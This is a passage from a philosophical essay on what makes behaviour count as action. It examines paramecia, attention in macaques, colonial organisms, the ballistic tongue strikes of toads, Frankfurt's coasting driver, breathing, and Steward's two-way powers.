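The second theory goes to the opposite extreme. Psychologists have found that people attribute agency to moving shapes on a screen, to the wind and to the sun. People seem to do this when a thing appears to move independently of them and of other forces. If moving in this way were enough for action, a swimming paramecium would act, and possibly an electron would too. Pollon points out that this theory might even deal with coughing and shivering better than Burge's own does, because these have obvious outside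 causes.

Burge's reply answers part of the objection. If he is offering only a rough description, the brain's control of shivering does not refute him, any more than flightless birds refute someone who describes birds as flying animals. It also seems too strong to call the account untestable. Burge's description implies that when a paramecium acts, something coordinates its parts, and this could have turned out to be false of the avoiding reaction. If the cilia of normal cells reversed only at the point of contact, as they do in Takahashi and Naitoh's mutants, the reaction would not have been coordinated behaviour of the whole cell. The account is untestable only if its defenders are prepared to change the description and the examples whenever they conflict.

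But the reply doesn't help with the paramecium. People disagree about whether it acts, and someone who doubts that it does still needs a reason to include it among things that act.

### Attention that the monkey directs

Buehler looks for a criterion in animals that psychologists have studied closely. A macaque searching some bushes for raspberries guides its visual attention from one place to the next. Then a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its view and captures its attention. The brain is at work in both kinds of shift, so comparing them may show what the monkey itself adds when it guides its attention.

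Psychologists distinguish two systems that direct attention. The exogenous system reacts quickly to things that stand out physically, such as a sudden flash, and is very hard to suppress. The endogenous system can be influenced by goals, beliefs and expectations. Both systems assign priorities to places on a kind of map of the visual scene, and attention goes to the place with the highest priority. Buehler argues that the exogenous system alone can explain the jump to the bright object, so guidance cannot consist in that system's activity.

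Influences from within the individual are not always guidance either. People who have repeatedly searched for a green diamond find green diamonds harder to ignore, even when they are later looking for a red circle. In an experiment by Soto and colleagues, people kept a red circle in memory while they searched a display for a green diamond. They were slower and less accurate if the display also contained a red circle, so their own memory interfered with the search. Buehler concludes from cases like these that a factor that interferes with a person's guidance cannot be that guidance.

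That leaves the central executive, the system that shares out a mind's limited processing and memory among the things the individual is doing. Psychologists identify it by its functions, which include switching between tasks, keeping relevant information in memory and inhibiting distractions. Buehler does not equate it with any particular part of the brain. When the macaque starts to search, its central executive activates a picture-like memory of a berry, which gives higher priority to places that look more like the berry. If the first place has no berry, attention moves to the next most likely one, and so on until something matches. The search involves some trial and error, but unlike a paramecium's turns, each new attempt depends on what the animal is looking for.

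Olivers and Eimer (2011), in a study that Buehler describes, tested what happens when central resources go to a memory. Participants memorised a colour, then searched a display and took a memory test on the colour, in an order they could predict in only one of two conditions. When they could not predict the order, they had to be ready for both tasks, and the memorised colour affected the search twice as much as when they could. Participants stored the colour in both conditions, so storage alone cannot explain the difference. Olivers and Eimer explain it by saying that the central executive gave resources to both the colour and the search target in the unpredictable condition.

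Their result supports a connection between central resources and the power of a memory to direct attention. It is also a problem for the rule that whatever interferes with guidance cannot be guidance. In the unpredictable condition, the colour interfered with the search because the person was also pursuing another goal. Since one thing that a person guides can disturb another, the rule needs an exception for conflicts between the person's own goals.

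Other experiments interfere with the executive directly. Lavie and colleagues had people search a display while generating random numbers or doing calculations. Distractors then caught their attention more often, and the more unrelated work they had to do, the longer the search took. Walther and Fei-Fei had people alternate between searching for a target and reporting the colour of the display's frame. Switching between tasks takes the central executive 200 to 800 milliseconds, and people did worse on the second task only when they had less than 200 milliseconds to switch. Buehler takes this to show that even starting a search requires the executive to switch tasks. Together, the experiments give good evidence that visual search depends on the central executive. To conclude that the executive's control is the person's guidance, Buehler also needs our judgements about which shifts people guide,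 and some idea of what good guidance looks like.

A commentator on Buehler's paper doubts that psychologists understand the central executive well enough to explain anything with it. Baddeley, who introduced it with Hitch in a 1974 model of memory, later called it virtually a homunculus, a little man in the head. He meant it as a marker for work that psychologists still had to explain. If the executive is a little man, saying that it guides attention only moves the agent inside the head. The three functions make this worry less serious, since each can be studied separately. But Buehler also says that the executive allocates resources for the sake of the individual's goals, and so takes for granted that we know which goals are the individual's.

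Another commentator denies that shifts of attention are guided even during a search, because attention always goes to the place with the highest priority, whether a goal or a bright light gave it that priority. The commentator compares the central executive to a mountain guide who only raises the odds of reaching the right summit, checks on arrival, and moves on to another if it was the wrong one. This criticism is fair if each shift has to be guided, but less convincing if the monkey guides the search as a whole. A search that continues after each mistake until it finds a berry compensates for what throws it off course, as Frankfurt requires of purposive movement.

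If that is right, Burge's treatment of saccades needs a qualification. The eyes usually jump to where attention goes, so some saccades in a search seem to be part of what the monkey does. Burge allows for this, because he says only that we do not normally attribute saccades to the individual.

In primates, executive control is a better criterion for agency than control by the central nervous system. Mental arithmetic would probably disrupt a person's search for a face in a crowd but not their shivering, although the brain controls both. Psychologists could test for this difference, and Pollon asks that an account of agency be testable in this way.

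### Animals without a central executive

Buehler thinks that many mammals, and possibly birds, have a central executive. Nobody knows whether sharks or spiders can switch, maintain and inhibit in the required way. Jellyfish, worms and ciliates (single-celled organisms such as the paramecium) may not have minds at all. If all guidance required a central executive and all action required guidance, none of these would act, and Frankfurt's spider would be a doubtful case. Buehler does not draw this conclusion, and proposes executive control as an account of guidance in primates only.

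For agents in general, Buehler makes only a looser conjecture, that guidance consists partly in control by central structures, which coordinate an individual's subsystems. Insects, spiders, octopuses and many fish have such structures, and Buehler suggests that even a ciliate's membrane might count as one. An animal with several kinds of behaviour would also benefit from something that selects among them based on its surroundings and internal state. An action also seems to need a certain unity to be the action of one agent, and a central structure could provide it.

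The argument from benefit shows only that central structures are useful, which does not make them part of what guidance is. The argument from unity is better, but it runs into the third step of Pollon's objection. In shivering, the hypothalamus responds to body temperature and activates muscles throughout the body, which looks like integration and coordination by a central structure. Buehler can answer that such control is only part of guidance, so it can occur without guidance. But then finding a central structure in a paramecium does not establish that the paramecium guides its swimming. The conjecture is more useful for ruling out candidates that move in a coordinated way but have no central structure behind the movement.

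### Colonies

A Portuguese man-of-war is a colony of many small animals that grow attached to one another, though it looks like a single jellyfish. Some of the animals catch prey, others digest it and others reproduce. They clearly work together, but Arnellos and Moreno list the colony's swimming and hunting among the cases in which it is unclear whether one integrated agent acts or many agents act together. Deer and monkeys raise the question of whether the animal or one of its parts is in control, but with a colony we first have to decide what the individual is.

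Arnellos and Moreno seek an answer by comparing four simpler or better understood organisms. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts in packs of around 100,000 cells, which they liken to wolves. The pack glides forward for nearly eight minutes and then reverses. But each cell responds only to its own chemical surroundings and to signals from its neighbours, and the pack's movement is the net effect of these local responses.

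The green alga *Volvox carteri* is a more deceptive case. A mature colony is a ball of about 2,000 swimming cells, each with two whip-like flagella, and 16 reproductive cells. It swims towards light at up to two or three metres an hour. As far as biologists know, the cells do not signal to one another. Each beats its flagella according to the light that reaches it. The cells pull in the same direction because they grew in fixed positions, with the most light-sensitive ones at the front. A jelly that makes up more than 99 per cent of the ball holds them in place. Arnellos and Moreno deny that the colony itself acts, because its swimming starts separately in each swimming cell.

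A change in voltage can reverse all of a paramecium's cilia, but nothing comparable connects the cells of *Volvox*, so in this respect the colony is more like the mutant paramecium. Burge's requirement of central coordination therefore distinguishes the normal paramecium from *Volvox* on grounds that have nothing to do with representation. The comparison also counts against his starting point that swimming is active behaviour. *Volvox* swims, so either the colony acts without central coordination or describing something as swimming does not show that it acts.

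The third organism is the Venus flytrap, whose traps snap shut on insects in about a tenth of a second. The trigger is fairly selective, because a trap usually closes only when something touches its hairs twice within about 20 seconds. But each trap works independently of the others, so one may be digesting while its neighbour is still open. Fast, well-timed movement in one part does not make the whole plant an agent.

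Only the jellyfish meets Arnellos and Moreno's standard. Its nervous system combines signals from many parts of the body and coordinates contractions in tissue that spreads over the whole animal. This lets the jellyfish swim, escape, catch prey and eat, and some box jellyfish reach 1.8 metres per second. Arnellos and Moreno say that the nervous system acts as a regulatory centre. The jellyfish has no brain and its nerve cells form a spread-out net, so the system is central in its role rather than its location, like the voltage of a paramecium.

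Arnellos and Moreno also require that the regulatory centre govern the animal's growth and metabolism, and that the animal's movements in turn maintain the centre. They report that an animal prevented from acting would eventually lose its nervous system, even if it were fed. This mutual dependence may well be part of what makes an animal one living thing, but it is less clearly necessary for each action, because an adult whose nervous system no longer regulated its growth could still swim away from a predator. The comparison with *Volvox* supports only the weaker requirement that something coordinate the movements of the whole organism.

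The authors do not apply their criterion to the man-of-war in detail. That would require finding out whether a single system regulates the movement, feeding and growth of all its members, or whether each member mostly regulates itself and affects the others through local signals. The colony and its members might all be agents. When eight people row a boat, each of them rows and the crew rows too. In the same way, a member of the colony might act by pulling in a tentacle while the colony acts by catching a fish. Burge's description of action does not exclude this. But when he requires behaviour "by the whole organism", he assumes it is settled where one organism ends and the next begins, which is not the case for the man-of-war.

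## A frog's tongue strike: action aimed in advance

A toad is clearly one individual, unlike a man-of-war, and it seems to be acting when it shoots its tongue at an insect, unlike a deer that freezes. But the tongue moves too fast for the toad to steer. If controlling a movement means correcting it while it is under way, the toad has no control over its tongue during the strike. Action might still require control, but not feedback, if preparing a movement well also counts as controlling it.

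### What the toad settles before launch

Nishikawa and Gans (1996), in *Mechanisms of Tongue Protraction and Narial Closure in the Marine Toad*, filmed marine toads (*Bufo marinus*) at 120 pictures a second as they caught waxworms. An average catch took 340 milliseconds, from the toad's first forward movement until its mouth closed. The tongue took only 31 of these to come out, and never more than 42 in a successful catch. A strike goes roughly like this:

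1. The toad turns its head towards the prey and moves forward. It can hardly aim its tongue separately from its head, so the position of the head settles the direction.
2. Before the mouth opens, touch sensors in the tongue send a signal to the brain, which holds back the muscles that close the jaw.
3. The lower jaw drops. At the same moment a muscle in the tongue shortens and stiffens it, and pulls it up and forward.
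4. The tongue passes over the front of the jaw and flies on under its own momentum, stretching to as much as 180 per cent of its resting length. Its tip accelerates at up to 31 times the acceleration due to gravity.

Nishikawa (1999), in *Neuromuscular control of prey capture in frogs*, concludes that animals with this kind of tongue use only feedforward control to coordinate tongue and jaw. The launch fixes the tongue's path, and nothing corrects it in flight, mainly because momentum carries the tongue for the last part of the way. The muscle that later pulls the tongue back might slow it a little but could not redirect it.

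Nishikawa and Gans also compared catches with misses. In two frog species with short tongues, catches and misses differed only after the tongue had touched the prey, presumably because the frog reacted to the contact. In the marine toad they differed earlier, because the tongue took 50 milliseconds to come out when the toad missed. Nishikawa and Gans infer that the toad had programmed the strike wrongly, but they analysed only one miss, so the mechanical argument is much stronger.

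The preparation has to be precise. In a simple model based on one filmed catch, Nishikawa and Gans shifted the tongue's movements relative to the jaw's by one video frame, or 8.3 milliseconds. The tongue hit the roof of the mouth if it started too early, and if it started too late, it first sank with the jaw and then strayed more than a centimetre from the path it took in the film.

The signal from the tongue seems to keep this timing right. When experimenters cut the nerve that carries it, toads still tried to feed, but their mouths stayed shut. Nishikawa treats the signal as part of feedforward control because it arrives before the launch and helps to set the movement up, though one could call it feedback, since it is information from the body.

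Other frogs strike differently. The African pig-nosed frog (*Hemisus marmoratum*) eats ants and termites, and its tongue telescopes out of its mouth slowly, at 14 centimetres per second. Ritter and Nishikawa (1995), in *The Kinematics and Mechanism of Prey Capture in the African Pig-Nosed Frog*, found that extending the tongue takes between 72 and 248 milliseconds, and longer when the termite is further away. The frog can bend its tongue left or right as it extends, and sometimes the tip touches the ground, lifts off and keeps going. *Phrynomantis bifasciatus* can aim its tongue anywhere within an arc of more than 200 degrees without moving its head (Meyers 2004). The green tree frog (*Hyla cinerea*) has a tongue that reaches only a few millimetres beyond its jaws. It lunges at its prey with its whole body, and can correct the tongue's movement during the strike.

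Some frogs can correct a tongue strike, but the marine toad and many others cannot. The review *Shooting Mechanisms in Nature* describes the marine toad's mechanism as probably the most common among frogs and toads.

### Purpose without feedback

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow discussed the frog's strike in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final state in which the behaving thing stands in a definite relation to something else, as when a tongue meets a fly. Signals from the goal modify some purposeful behaviour while it is under way, as when a torpedo seeks its target. They argue that a frog striking at a fly gets no such feedback, because the strike is over before a signal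 could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback, so in their terms the frog's strike is purposeful but not teleological.

The measurements support their view of the marine toad, but not of the pig-nosed frog. They are less convincing when they classify prediction as a refinement of feedback. Their example is a cat that runs towards where a mouse is going to be. Salamanders also predict, but their tongues move too fast to be corrected mid-strike. According to *The Role of Motion Extrapolation in Amphibian Prey Capture*, a salamander aims at where a fly will be when its tongue arrives, which it works out from the fly's average motion over about 175 milliseconds. If the fly turns in the meantime, the tongue hits where the fly would have been.

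Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow established that purposeful behaviour need not involve feedback. They did not try to say when a purpose belongs to the behaving individual, and they called some machines purposeful. To explain when purposeful behaviour is action, we need an account of control that covers movements not corrected by feedback and connects them to an individual.

### Kelley's control theory

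Kelley offers such an account. An action, on this theory, is a movement that the mover controls, and a movement is any change in an individual's body or mind. Control is always control under some description. I may control the movement of my arm as "raising my arm" but not as "knocking over a cup". An individual controls its own movement under a description if it meets three conditions:

- **Aim.** During the movement, the individual aims at moving in the way described. To aim at something is to represent it favourably or as something to be brought about. The representation must belong to the individual, and not just to one of its parts.
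- **Modal support.** It is no accident that the movement matches the aim. They would still have matched if the circumstances, or the aim itself, had been slightly different.
- **Explanation.** The aim is part of what explains this non-accidental success. The rest of the explanation consists mostly of facts about the individual's own body or mind, or else of outside mechanisms that the individual is using as a means.

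An aim need not be conscious. A pianist playing the *Moonlight Sonata* may not know what one finger is doing at a given moment. But if a motor representation (the brain's specification of a movement) sets the finger's speed and direction for the sake of playing the piece, Kelley counts that as an aim of the pianist's. Control comes in degrees because modal support does.

Kelley uses two basketball players to show that control comes in different kinds. One makes her free throws whether she is fresh or tired, indoors or outdoors, in warm or cold air. The other succeeds only when conditions are exactly right, but then she can sink the ball in any way she likes, whether cleanly, off the backboard or off the front of the rim. The second player has little of the robustness that guidance requires on Frankfurt's account, since a slight change in conditions would make her miss, but her throws follow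 her aims very closely. Kelley concludes that both players have significant control and that Frankfurt recognised only one kind.

Neither kind requires feedback. A mechanism that compensates for disturbances can make success robust, but so can thorough preparation. Kelley contrasts a leopard, which may guide its attack from start to finish, with a frog catching a fly, which she calls "point-and-shoot" action. Her human example, in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action* (2022), is Ananya, who has had a stroke and moves her leg with a remote control that lets her choose the speed, direction and path of a kick. Kelley argues that the kick is Ananya's intentional action, even though she does it by pressing a button. She thinks the main obstacle to accepting this is the widespread idea that an agent must have enough control at the time of the action.

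Someone might object that the modal condition makes action depend on things that never happened. On this objection, if you raise your arm because you aim to, you have still raised it even if any change in the situation or in your aim would have made you fail. Kelley replies that if your aim explains why the arm went up, it must make some difference to what the arm does, and that is already a fact about what would have happened otherwise. This seems right, but it supports only a very weak version of the condition.

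### Digestion and the nervous climber

Because of the explanation condition, the person who aims to digest when their stomach gurgles does not control their digestion, even though it has plenty of modal support. Kelley also considers someone who eats *in order to* digest. This person's aim explains the eating and, through it, the digesting, so Kelley accepts that the digesting may be an action, much as losing weight can be. But it would be an action only under a very general description, since the aim doesn't explain any particular contraction of the stomach. This is surprising, and it shows how much the theory lets a person do by starting a process and leaving the body to finish it.

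Davidson's nervous climber is a harder case because everything relevant happens inside him. The aim of dropping the man on his rope is the climber's own, and it helps explain the drop, along with facts about his nerves and hands.

Kelley has two replies. The cautious one is that the explanation must involve the right sort of facts about the individual. This leaves the problem of deviant causal chains unsolved, although Kelley points out that many philosophical theories face it too. The other reply, which she prefers, is that the climber does have a little control. The drop is fairly robust, and it depends on his aim, since he would have held on if he had intended to. But he does not control *when* he lets go. Whether the drop is an action then depends on how much control an action needs, which Kelley does not specify.

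This reply wrongly makes the climber's control depend on how reliably his nerves make him let go. Suppose he is so anxious that any intention to let go always opens his hand at once. His success is now extremely robust, and he would still have held on if he had intended to. By Kelley's measure he has gained control, but intuitively he has only become more nervous. Control must therefore depend not only on modal support but also on whether the aim shapes the details of the movement. The climber's aim doesn't, because a fit of nerves opens the hand in the same way whatever exactly he had in mind.

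### Whether the toad controls its strike

The toad's strike differs from the climber's drop because what happens before launch fits the strike to its target. If the waxworm had been a little further to the left, the toad would have turned its head further and could still have hit it, though it misses if the waxworm moves after launch. Kelley requires only *enough* modal support, which the adjustments before launch can provide. The strike must be timed to within a few milliseconds, but its success isn't a matter of luck as long as something in the toad reliably gets the timing right.

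Frogs also strike in different ways at different prey. The leopard frog (*Rana pipiens*), whose tongue is also ballistic, takes a 1.5-centimetre piece of earthworm with its tongue but seizes pieces of 2 centimetres or more in its jaws. In *A prey-type dependent hypoglossal feedback system in the frog rana pipiens*, Anderson and Nishikawa found that the frog needs the signal from its tongue to open its mouth for small prey. Nishikawa reports that without this signal, the frog never opens its mouth for the 1.5-centimetre pieces and switches at random between the two methods for the 2-centimetre ones. So the intact frog uses both its eyes and its tongue to select a method before it strikes. Marine toads also vary their strikes. In *XROMM Analysis of Feeding Mechanics in Toads*, an X-ray study, the tongue's maximum outward stretch ranged from 92 to 264 per cent of its resting length. This variation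 rules out a single fixed movement, but does not by itself show that a toad matches its reach to the distance.

The toad's strike easily meets the explanation condition, because the muscles, the jaw and even the tongue's momentum are facts about the toad's body. A dart in flight, by contrast, is not part of the player. In *Acting with Objects* (2025), Kelley argues that an individual's own actions are limited to changes in its own parts, and that when someone moves an object, the change in the object is a *joint* action of the person and the object. On this view, the tongue's flight can be the toad's action alone, while a dart's flight could be at most a joint action.

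It is doubtful whether a striking toad aims at anything. Kelley denies that reflexes are actions, because in a reflex an animal responds directly to a stimulus without aiming at anything. A toad's strike may be only an elaborate reflex. The leopard frog's choice of method is some evidence against this. The nerve-cutting experiments provide more, because toads that could no longer open their mouths to feed eventually learned another way to open them. One succeeded on its thirteenth attempt, the day after the operation, and another needed more than 35 attempts over 25 days. Their persistence suggests that they had a goal. But paramecia learn too, and trial and error can produce this result without any representation of the goal.

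Even if there is a representation of the tongue reaching the prey, it must belong to the toad, not merely to a circuit in its brain. Kelley acknowledges that she has no full account of what makes a representation belong to an individual. Buehler's appeal to the individual's goals has the same gap. The physiology therefore supports the conditional conclusion that if the toad aims at its prey, it can control the strike without feedback while the tongue is in flight.

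### How much control, and over what

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, also understands control as reliable success across a range of circumstances. Kelley describes this as a theory based on success rates, whereas her own theory concerns what would have happened under small changes. A success rate can be measured, but it depends heavily on which circumstances are included, as the figures for frogs show. Nishikawa's review gives an accuracy of about 33 per cent for species with ballistic tongues, about 95 per cent for species like the green tree frog, and more than 99 per cent for species like the pig-nosed frog. Yet the marine toads in the 1996 experiments caught between 66 and 100 per cent of their prey before surgery. The difference may be because the experimenters placed the waxworms so that they crawled straight towards the toad.

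How much control a toad has thus depends partly on whether we count prey that runs sideways. Shepherd needs a principled way to choose the circumstances, and Kelley needs one to decide which changes are small. The versatile basketball player raises the same problem, since her success rate is high on a perfect day but very low over a season.

A low hit rate would not show that the strikes are accidents, because someone who hits the bullseye with every third dart is an outstanding player. Kelley allows that even an unskilled player's lucky bullseye can be an action if the threshold is low, because the player would have hit the floor if they had aimed at it. A miss can also be an action. A basketball player who misses a free throw has controlled the movement as "attempting a free throw", though not as "making a free throw". Similarly, a toad that misses may still have struck *at* the waxworm.

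In *Experts and Deviants* (2016), Wayne Wu holds that a single movement can be controlled in some of its features and automatic in others. An agent controls the features that come from its intention to act in that way, and the rest are automatic. If we grant the toad something that plays the role of an intention, it plausibly controls which waxworm it strikes. The straight path of the tongue and the timing of the jaw are probably automatic.

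Kelley also treats control as relative to a feature or description, but draws the boundary differently from Wu. For Wu, the exact angle of a pianist's finger is automatic if the pianist's intention leaves it open, whereas Kelley thinks the pianist controls the angle as long as a motor representation specifies it for the sake of the music. By Kelley's reasoning, a toad might control the timing of its jaw. Wu's boundary seems better here because it separates the toad's goal from the details its nervous system determines. On either view, the lack of correction during the strike limits how much the toad controls but doesn't show that it controls nothing.

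### Kelley's answer to Burge

A paramecium has a weaker case than a toad because, if Burge is right that it represents no goals, it fails the aim condition, however well its cilia work together. Kelley replies to Burge in two stages. She first treats his sense of action as simply broader than hers. She is concerned with what she calls reflexive action, in which an agent succeeds by its own standards. She avoids the phrase "goal-directed", partly because it suggests feedback, which the frog's strike lacks, and partly because it also fits a sunflower that grows towards the sun but has no aim. So far the two accounts do not conflict, and Kelley notes that Burge's own category of agents that represent their goals comes close to hers.

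She goes further and claims that *all* genuine action is reflexive, so Burge is mistaken about simple organisms. She admits that she has not fully argued for this, because it requires settling how to judge a theory of action in the broadest sense, and she refers to work in progress. Kelley's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a March 2024 talk called "Four Arguments Against Minimalism about Action", which from its title looks like part of that work, but no publication under that name.

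To test whether the dispute is only about words, we can describe the case without the word "action". Burge and Kelley can agree that a paramecium's swimming is coordinated behaviour of the whole cell that serves its needs. They can also agree that the cell has no standards of its own by which it could succeed. If there were nothing more to the dispute, they would differ only over whether to call such coordinated behaviour "action" or to reserve the word for behaviour that can succeed by the organism's own standards.

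Kelley started from contrasts like the one between a squirrel that jumps and a squirrel that somebody pushes. A paramecium that swims across a pond differs in a similar way from one that a current sweeps across. If only reflexive control separates doing from mere happening, both journeys merely happen to the paramecium, which is hard to believe. Kelley could say that swimming is neither action nor mere happening, but then reflexive control would explain an important part of the contrast she started from, not all of it.

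Kelley can easily explain why stamping one's feet to keep warm is an action and shivering is not, because only the stamping carries out one of the person's aims. This is harder for Burge, who has to rely on central behavioural capacities, and nobody has yet said clearly which capacities these are.

There may be a position between the two. Kelley mentions David Heering's suggestion that an agent might succeed by its own standards just by exercising an ability, without needing to represent anything. She replies that someone would have to explain why exercising an ability counts as success for the agent when it serves none of the agent's aims. Burge's natural norms could provide an explanation, because a paramecium that feeds well is doing well as a paramecium. But the cell did not set that standard, and Kelley holds that success is the agent's own because the agent sets the standard.

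## A driver coasting downhill: control that is held but not used

A marine toad prepares its strike carefully but cannot change it once the tongue is in the air. In Harry Frankfurt's best-known example, by contrast, a driver could intervene but doesn't. His car is coasting downhill, moved only by gravity, and he is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never brakes or turns the wheel. In the passage that Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt holds that the car may still be moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively.

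This is standby control, and Frankfurt thinks bodily movement can work the same way. Someone crossing a room may never stumble, so whatever in their body would correct a stumble is never used. The walking is still purposive, because something would correct it if it were about to fail. Guidance therefore doesn't require an agent to cause each stage of a movement, and it doesn't depend on how the movement began.

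The driver is awkward for Davidson's standard theory because no belief or desire is making the car move. Alfred Mele, who defends causal theories, suggested that a standing intention sustains the driving. *Agentially Controlled Action* (Hendrickx 2023) reports a reply by the philosopher Zhu that such an intention might spoil the action. A driver who keeps trying to intervene when the car is rolling well will probably make things worse. But an intention could also work by keeping the driver's foot off the brake, so Zhu's reply isn't decisive.

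### Di Nucci's argument from missing control

Di Nucci's case against causal theories starts from the intuition that "control identifies agency". It uses Davidson's nervous climber and the example of a gunman whose shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample his enemy to death. The gunman wanted this death and caused it, but it would be odd to say that he shot his enemy dead intentionally, because he had no control over the pigs. A theory based only on what came before the movement leaves control out.

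Di Nucci argues against the idea that a movement is an action *because* mental states with the right content caused it, but doesn't deny that actions have causes or that intentions are sometimes among them. Di Nucci suggests that the ability to intervene may be a disposition. A driver can have the ability to brake without ever braking, just as a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Such a disposition can exist even if earlier events determine everything that happens.

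The climber and the gunman show at most that action needs control. It is much harder to show that readiness to intervene is enough.

### An arm that somebody else moves

In 2021 the philosopher Asma offered a counterexample in which a physiotherapist moves a patient's arm up and down, holding it loosely enough that the patient could stop the movement at any time. The patient has standby control over the arm, but the physiotherapist moves it.

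Asma then considers the conditions that guidance theorists have added. Zhu at one point requires an intention, but a patient who intends the arm to go up and down still isn't moving it. For intentional action, Di Nucci requires that we could reasonably expect the agent to know, or find out, what they are doing. This explains why someone who dials a friend's old number does not intentionally phone the stranger who was given it overnight. But it doesn't exclude the patient's case, because the patient knows that the arm is moving. Pollard, who writes about habits, requires the movement to be part of the agent's nature. Roughly, it must have a personal history and come without effort. The patient's arm movements might meet this condition after years of weekly appointments.

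Asma concludes that guidance theories can exclude the case only by bringing back mental states as causes. Asma prefers Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe it. The patient, by contrast, learns what the arm is doing by feeling it move. Anscombe's view may be a good account of human intentional action, but it helps little with spiders or paramecia.

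Frankfurt can reply in part that he requires readiness to keep a movement on course, which a patient who can merely stop the arm doesn't have. If the physiotherapist's hand slipped, the arm would drop. But suppose the patient would instead take over at once and finish the exercise. The patient is then in much the same position as the driver, with the physiotherapist in place of gravity, but the physiotherapist is still the one moving the arm. A driving instructor with a second set of controls raises the same difficulty, because the instructor would correct any serious mistake but the learner is driving.

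So readiness is not enough when someone else controls the movement. It might still be enough for the coasting driver, since gravity isn't steering the car. Breathing is a harder case because the other controller is part of the agent's own body.

### Ordinary breathing

Sensors in the brain stem and near large arteries monitor the gases in the blood, chiefly carbon dioxide. When the levels drift too far, centres in the brain stem use the muscles of the diaphragm, ribs and abdomen to change the depth and rhythm of breathing. This is feedback control, and it normally runs without the person doing anything. People can also breathe actively, for instance when they meditate or catch their breath after a run. Active breathing uses largely the same muscles, and often the same signals from the blood, but it also involves the motor cortex, a part of the brain that sends commands for voluntary movement.

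Hendrickx uses this against "mere capacity views", on which being able to intervene in a movement is enough to make it an action. A person can take over almost any breath, and does so when the automatic system starts to fall short and they feel out of breath. Like the driver, they are ready to intervene if necessary, so on a mere capacity view every ordinary breath is an action. Yet Di Nucci and Mele both use breathing as a standard example of something that is not an action.

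The view has other odd results. It may imply that sleepers are acting all night, since they sometimes wake up and gasp for air. Someone who has nearly drowned may be unable to override their breathing for a while, and during that time their breathing would not be an action, though it is one for the rest of their life. Hendrickx's best argument is that the brain stem and spinal cord can produce ordinary breathing on their own, and adding a system that could override them but never does leaves the breathing exactly the same. It is hard to see how adding that unused system could turn the breathing into something the person does.

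Di Nucci has answered that we lack guidance over breathing because we can't avoid it forever. But nobody can hold an arm up forever either, and raising an arm is an action. Hendrickx adds that we can put off some automatic movements indefinitely. People can keep suppressing the swallowing reflex as long as their mouth is empty, and patients with a fear of swallowing avoid it for long stretches. Requiring awareness of the ability to intervene doesn't help. If the awareness must be conscious, the requirement is too strong, because a driver changing gear isn't usually thinking about how to correct a slip. Requiring only background awareness wouldn't exclude breathing, since everyone has that awareness about breathing.

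Burge would presumably class ordinary breathing as passive behaviour, along with shivering and coughing. But breathing is much easier than shivering to coordinate with other activities, such as swimming or speaking. If behaviour were central merely because an animal can coordinate it with other things, every ordinary breath would count as central. Burge does better to require that central capacities actually operate in an action.

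### Many small interventions

Hendrickx proposes that agents control a movement only if they actually intervene as it unfolds, although the interventions may be tiny. The evidence comes from work on attention and decision. Wu argues that acting always involves selection. For example, we can pick up a glass with either hand and with various grips, and attention helps us select one way and keep to it. On Buehler's account, a central executive directs attention in line with the individual's goals. Sripada analyses self-control, such as leaving a treat alone, as a series of small mental acts. He also holds that people keep making decisions between options during an action, each taking a few hundred milliseconds. Breathing fits this pattern, because the cortex is active throughout an active breath, not only at its start.

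On this account, the coasting driver is watching the road and deciding, moment by moment, to leave the controls alone. If she closed her eyes or let her mind wander, she would no longer be in control.

This seems right about closed eyes, but it doesn't favour Hendrickx over Frankfurt. A driver who can't see the road can't intervene effectively, so she fails Frankfurt's condition too. Watching the road also does nothing to the car; it only keeps the driver ready to intervene. The research makes it plausible that human readiness takes continual mental work, which usefully corrects the picture of an idle driver, but it doesn't show that she is intervening in the car's movement.

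Hendrickx's proposal also faces the circularity that led Di Nucci to treat guidance as passive. If people control their movements by making small decisions, and deciding is something they do, we need to know what makes those decisions actions. Appealing to still smaller decisions starts a regress. If the small decisions need no further intervention, some actions don't require intervention. Hendrickx relies here on Buehler's argument that the executive's work belongs to the individual because it integrates the other subsystems. That argument at best covers animals that have an executive.

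The objection from breathing doesn't depend on this proposal, because it requires only that the brain stem, not the person, is controlling ordinary breathing.

### Steward's two-way power

Helen Steward thinks agency requires more than readiness. She holds that agents have two-way powers, which she defines in *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020) as powers that an agent can exercise or not at a given moment, even holding everything before that moment fixed. Water has only a one-way power to dissolve copper sulphate, because under the right conditions it cannot fail to do so. But someone sitting in a chair can stand up now or stay seated, and in doing either *settles* what happens next. This needn't involve deliberation. In *Animal Agency* (2022), Steward counts absent-minded fiddling with jewellery as action.

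If the past and the laws of nature had already fixed what the sitter would do, the sitter would have nothing left to settle. Steward (2017), in *Action as Downward Causation*, therefore concludes that agency requires indeterminism. This requirement is much stronger than Di Nucci's, because a driver in a deterministic world could still have the disposition to brake, but not the two-way power.

A two-way power requires more than chance. A radium atom may or may not emit a particle at a given moment, whatever happened before. Steward once counted this as a two-way power but now thinks that was a mistake, because the timing of the emission does not depend on any property the radium has at that time. The outcome has to be up to the agent. Steward concedes that much more needs to be said about how an outcome can be neither determined nor a matter of chance.

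Kim Frost poses a dilemma for anyone who holds that two-way powers are a distinct kind of power. If acting and refraining are both exercises of one power, such as the power to act, then that power is an ordinary one-way power. If they are not, there are two one-way powers. Frost thinks that Aristotle's account of rational powers can resolve the dilemma. Steward instead answers that the "two ways" are exercising the power and not exercising it. The power to sing is exercised only by singing, but a singer who has the opportunity may also stay silent.

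Eagle, reviewing Steward's 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, objects that we would still call animals agents even if physicists found that deterministic laws govern every particle in their bodies. This is a good reason to doubt that our ordinary idea of an agent includes indeterminism, since we decide whether a dog fetched a stick without knowing whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

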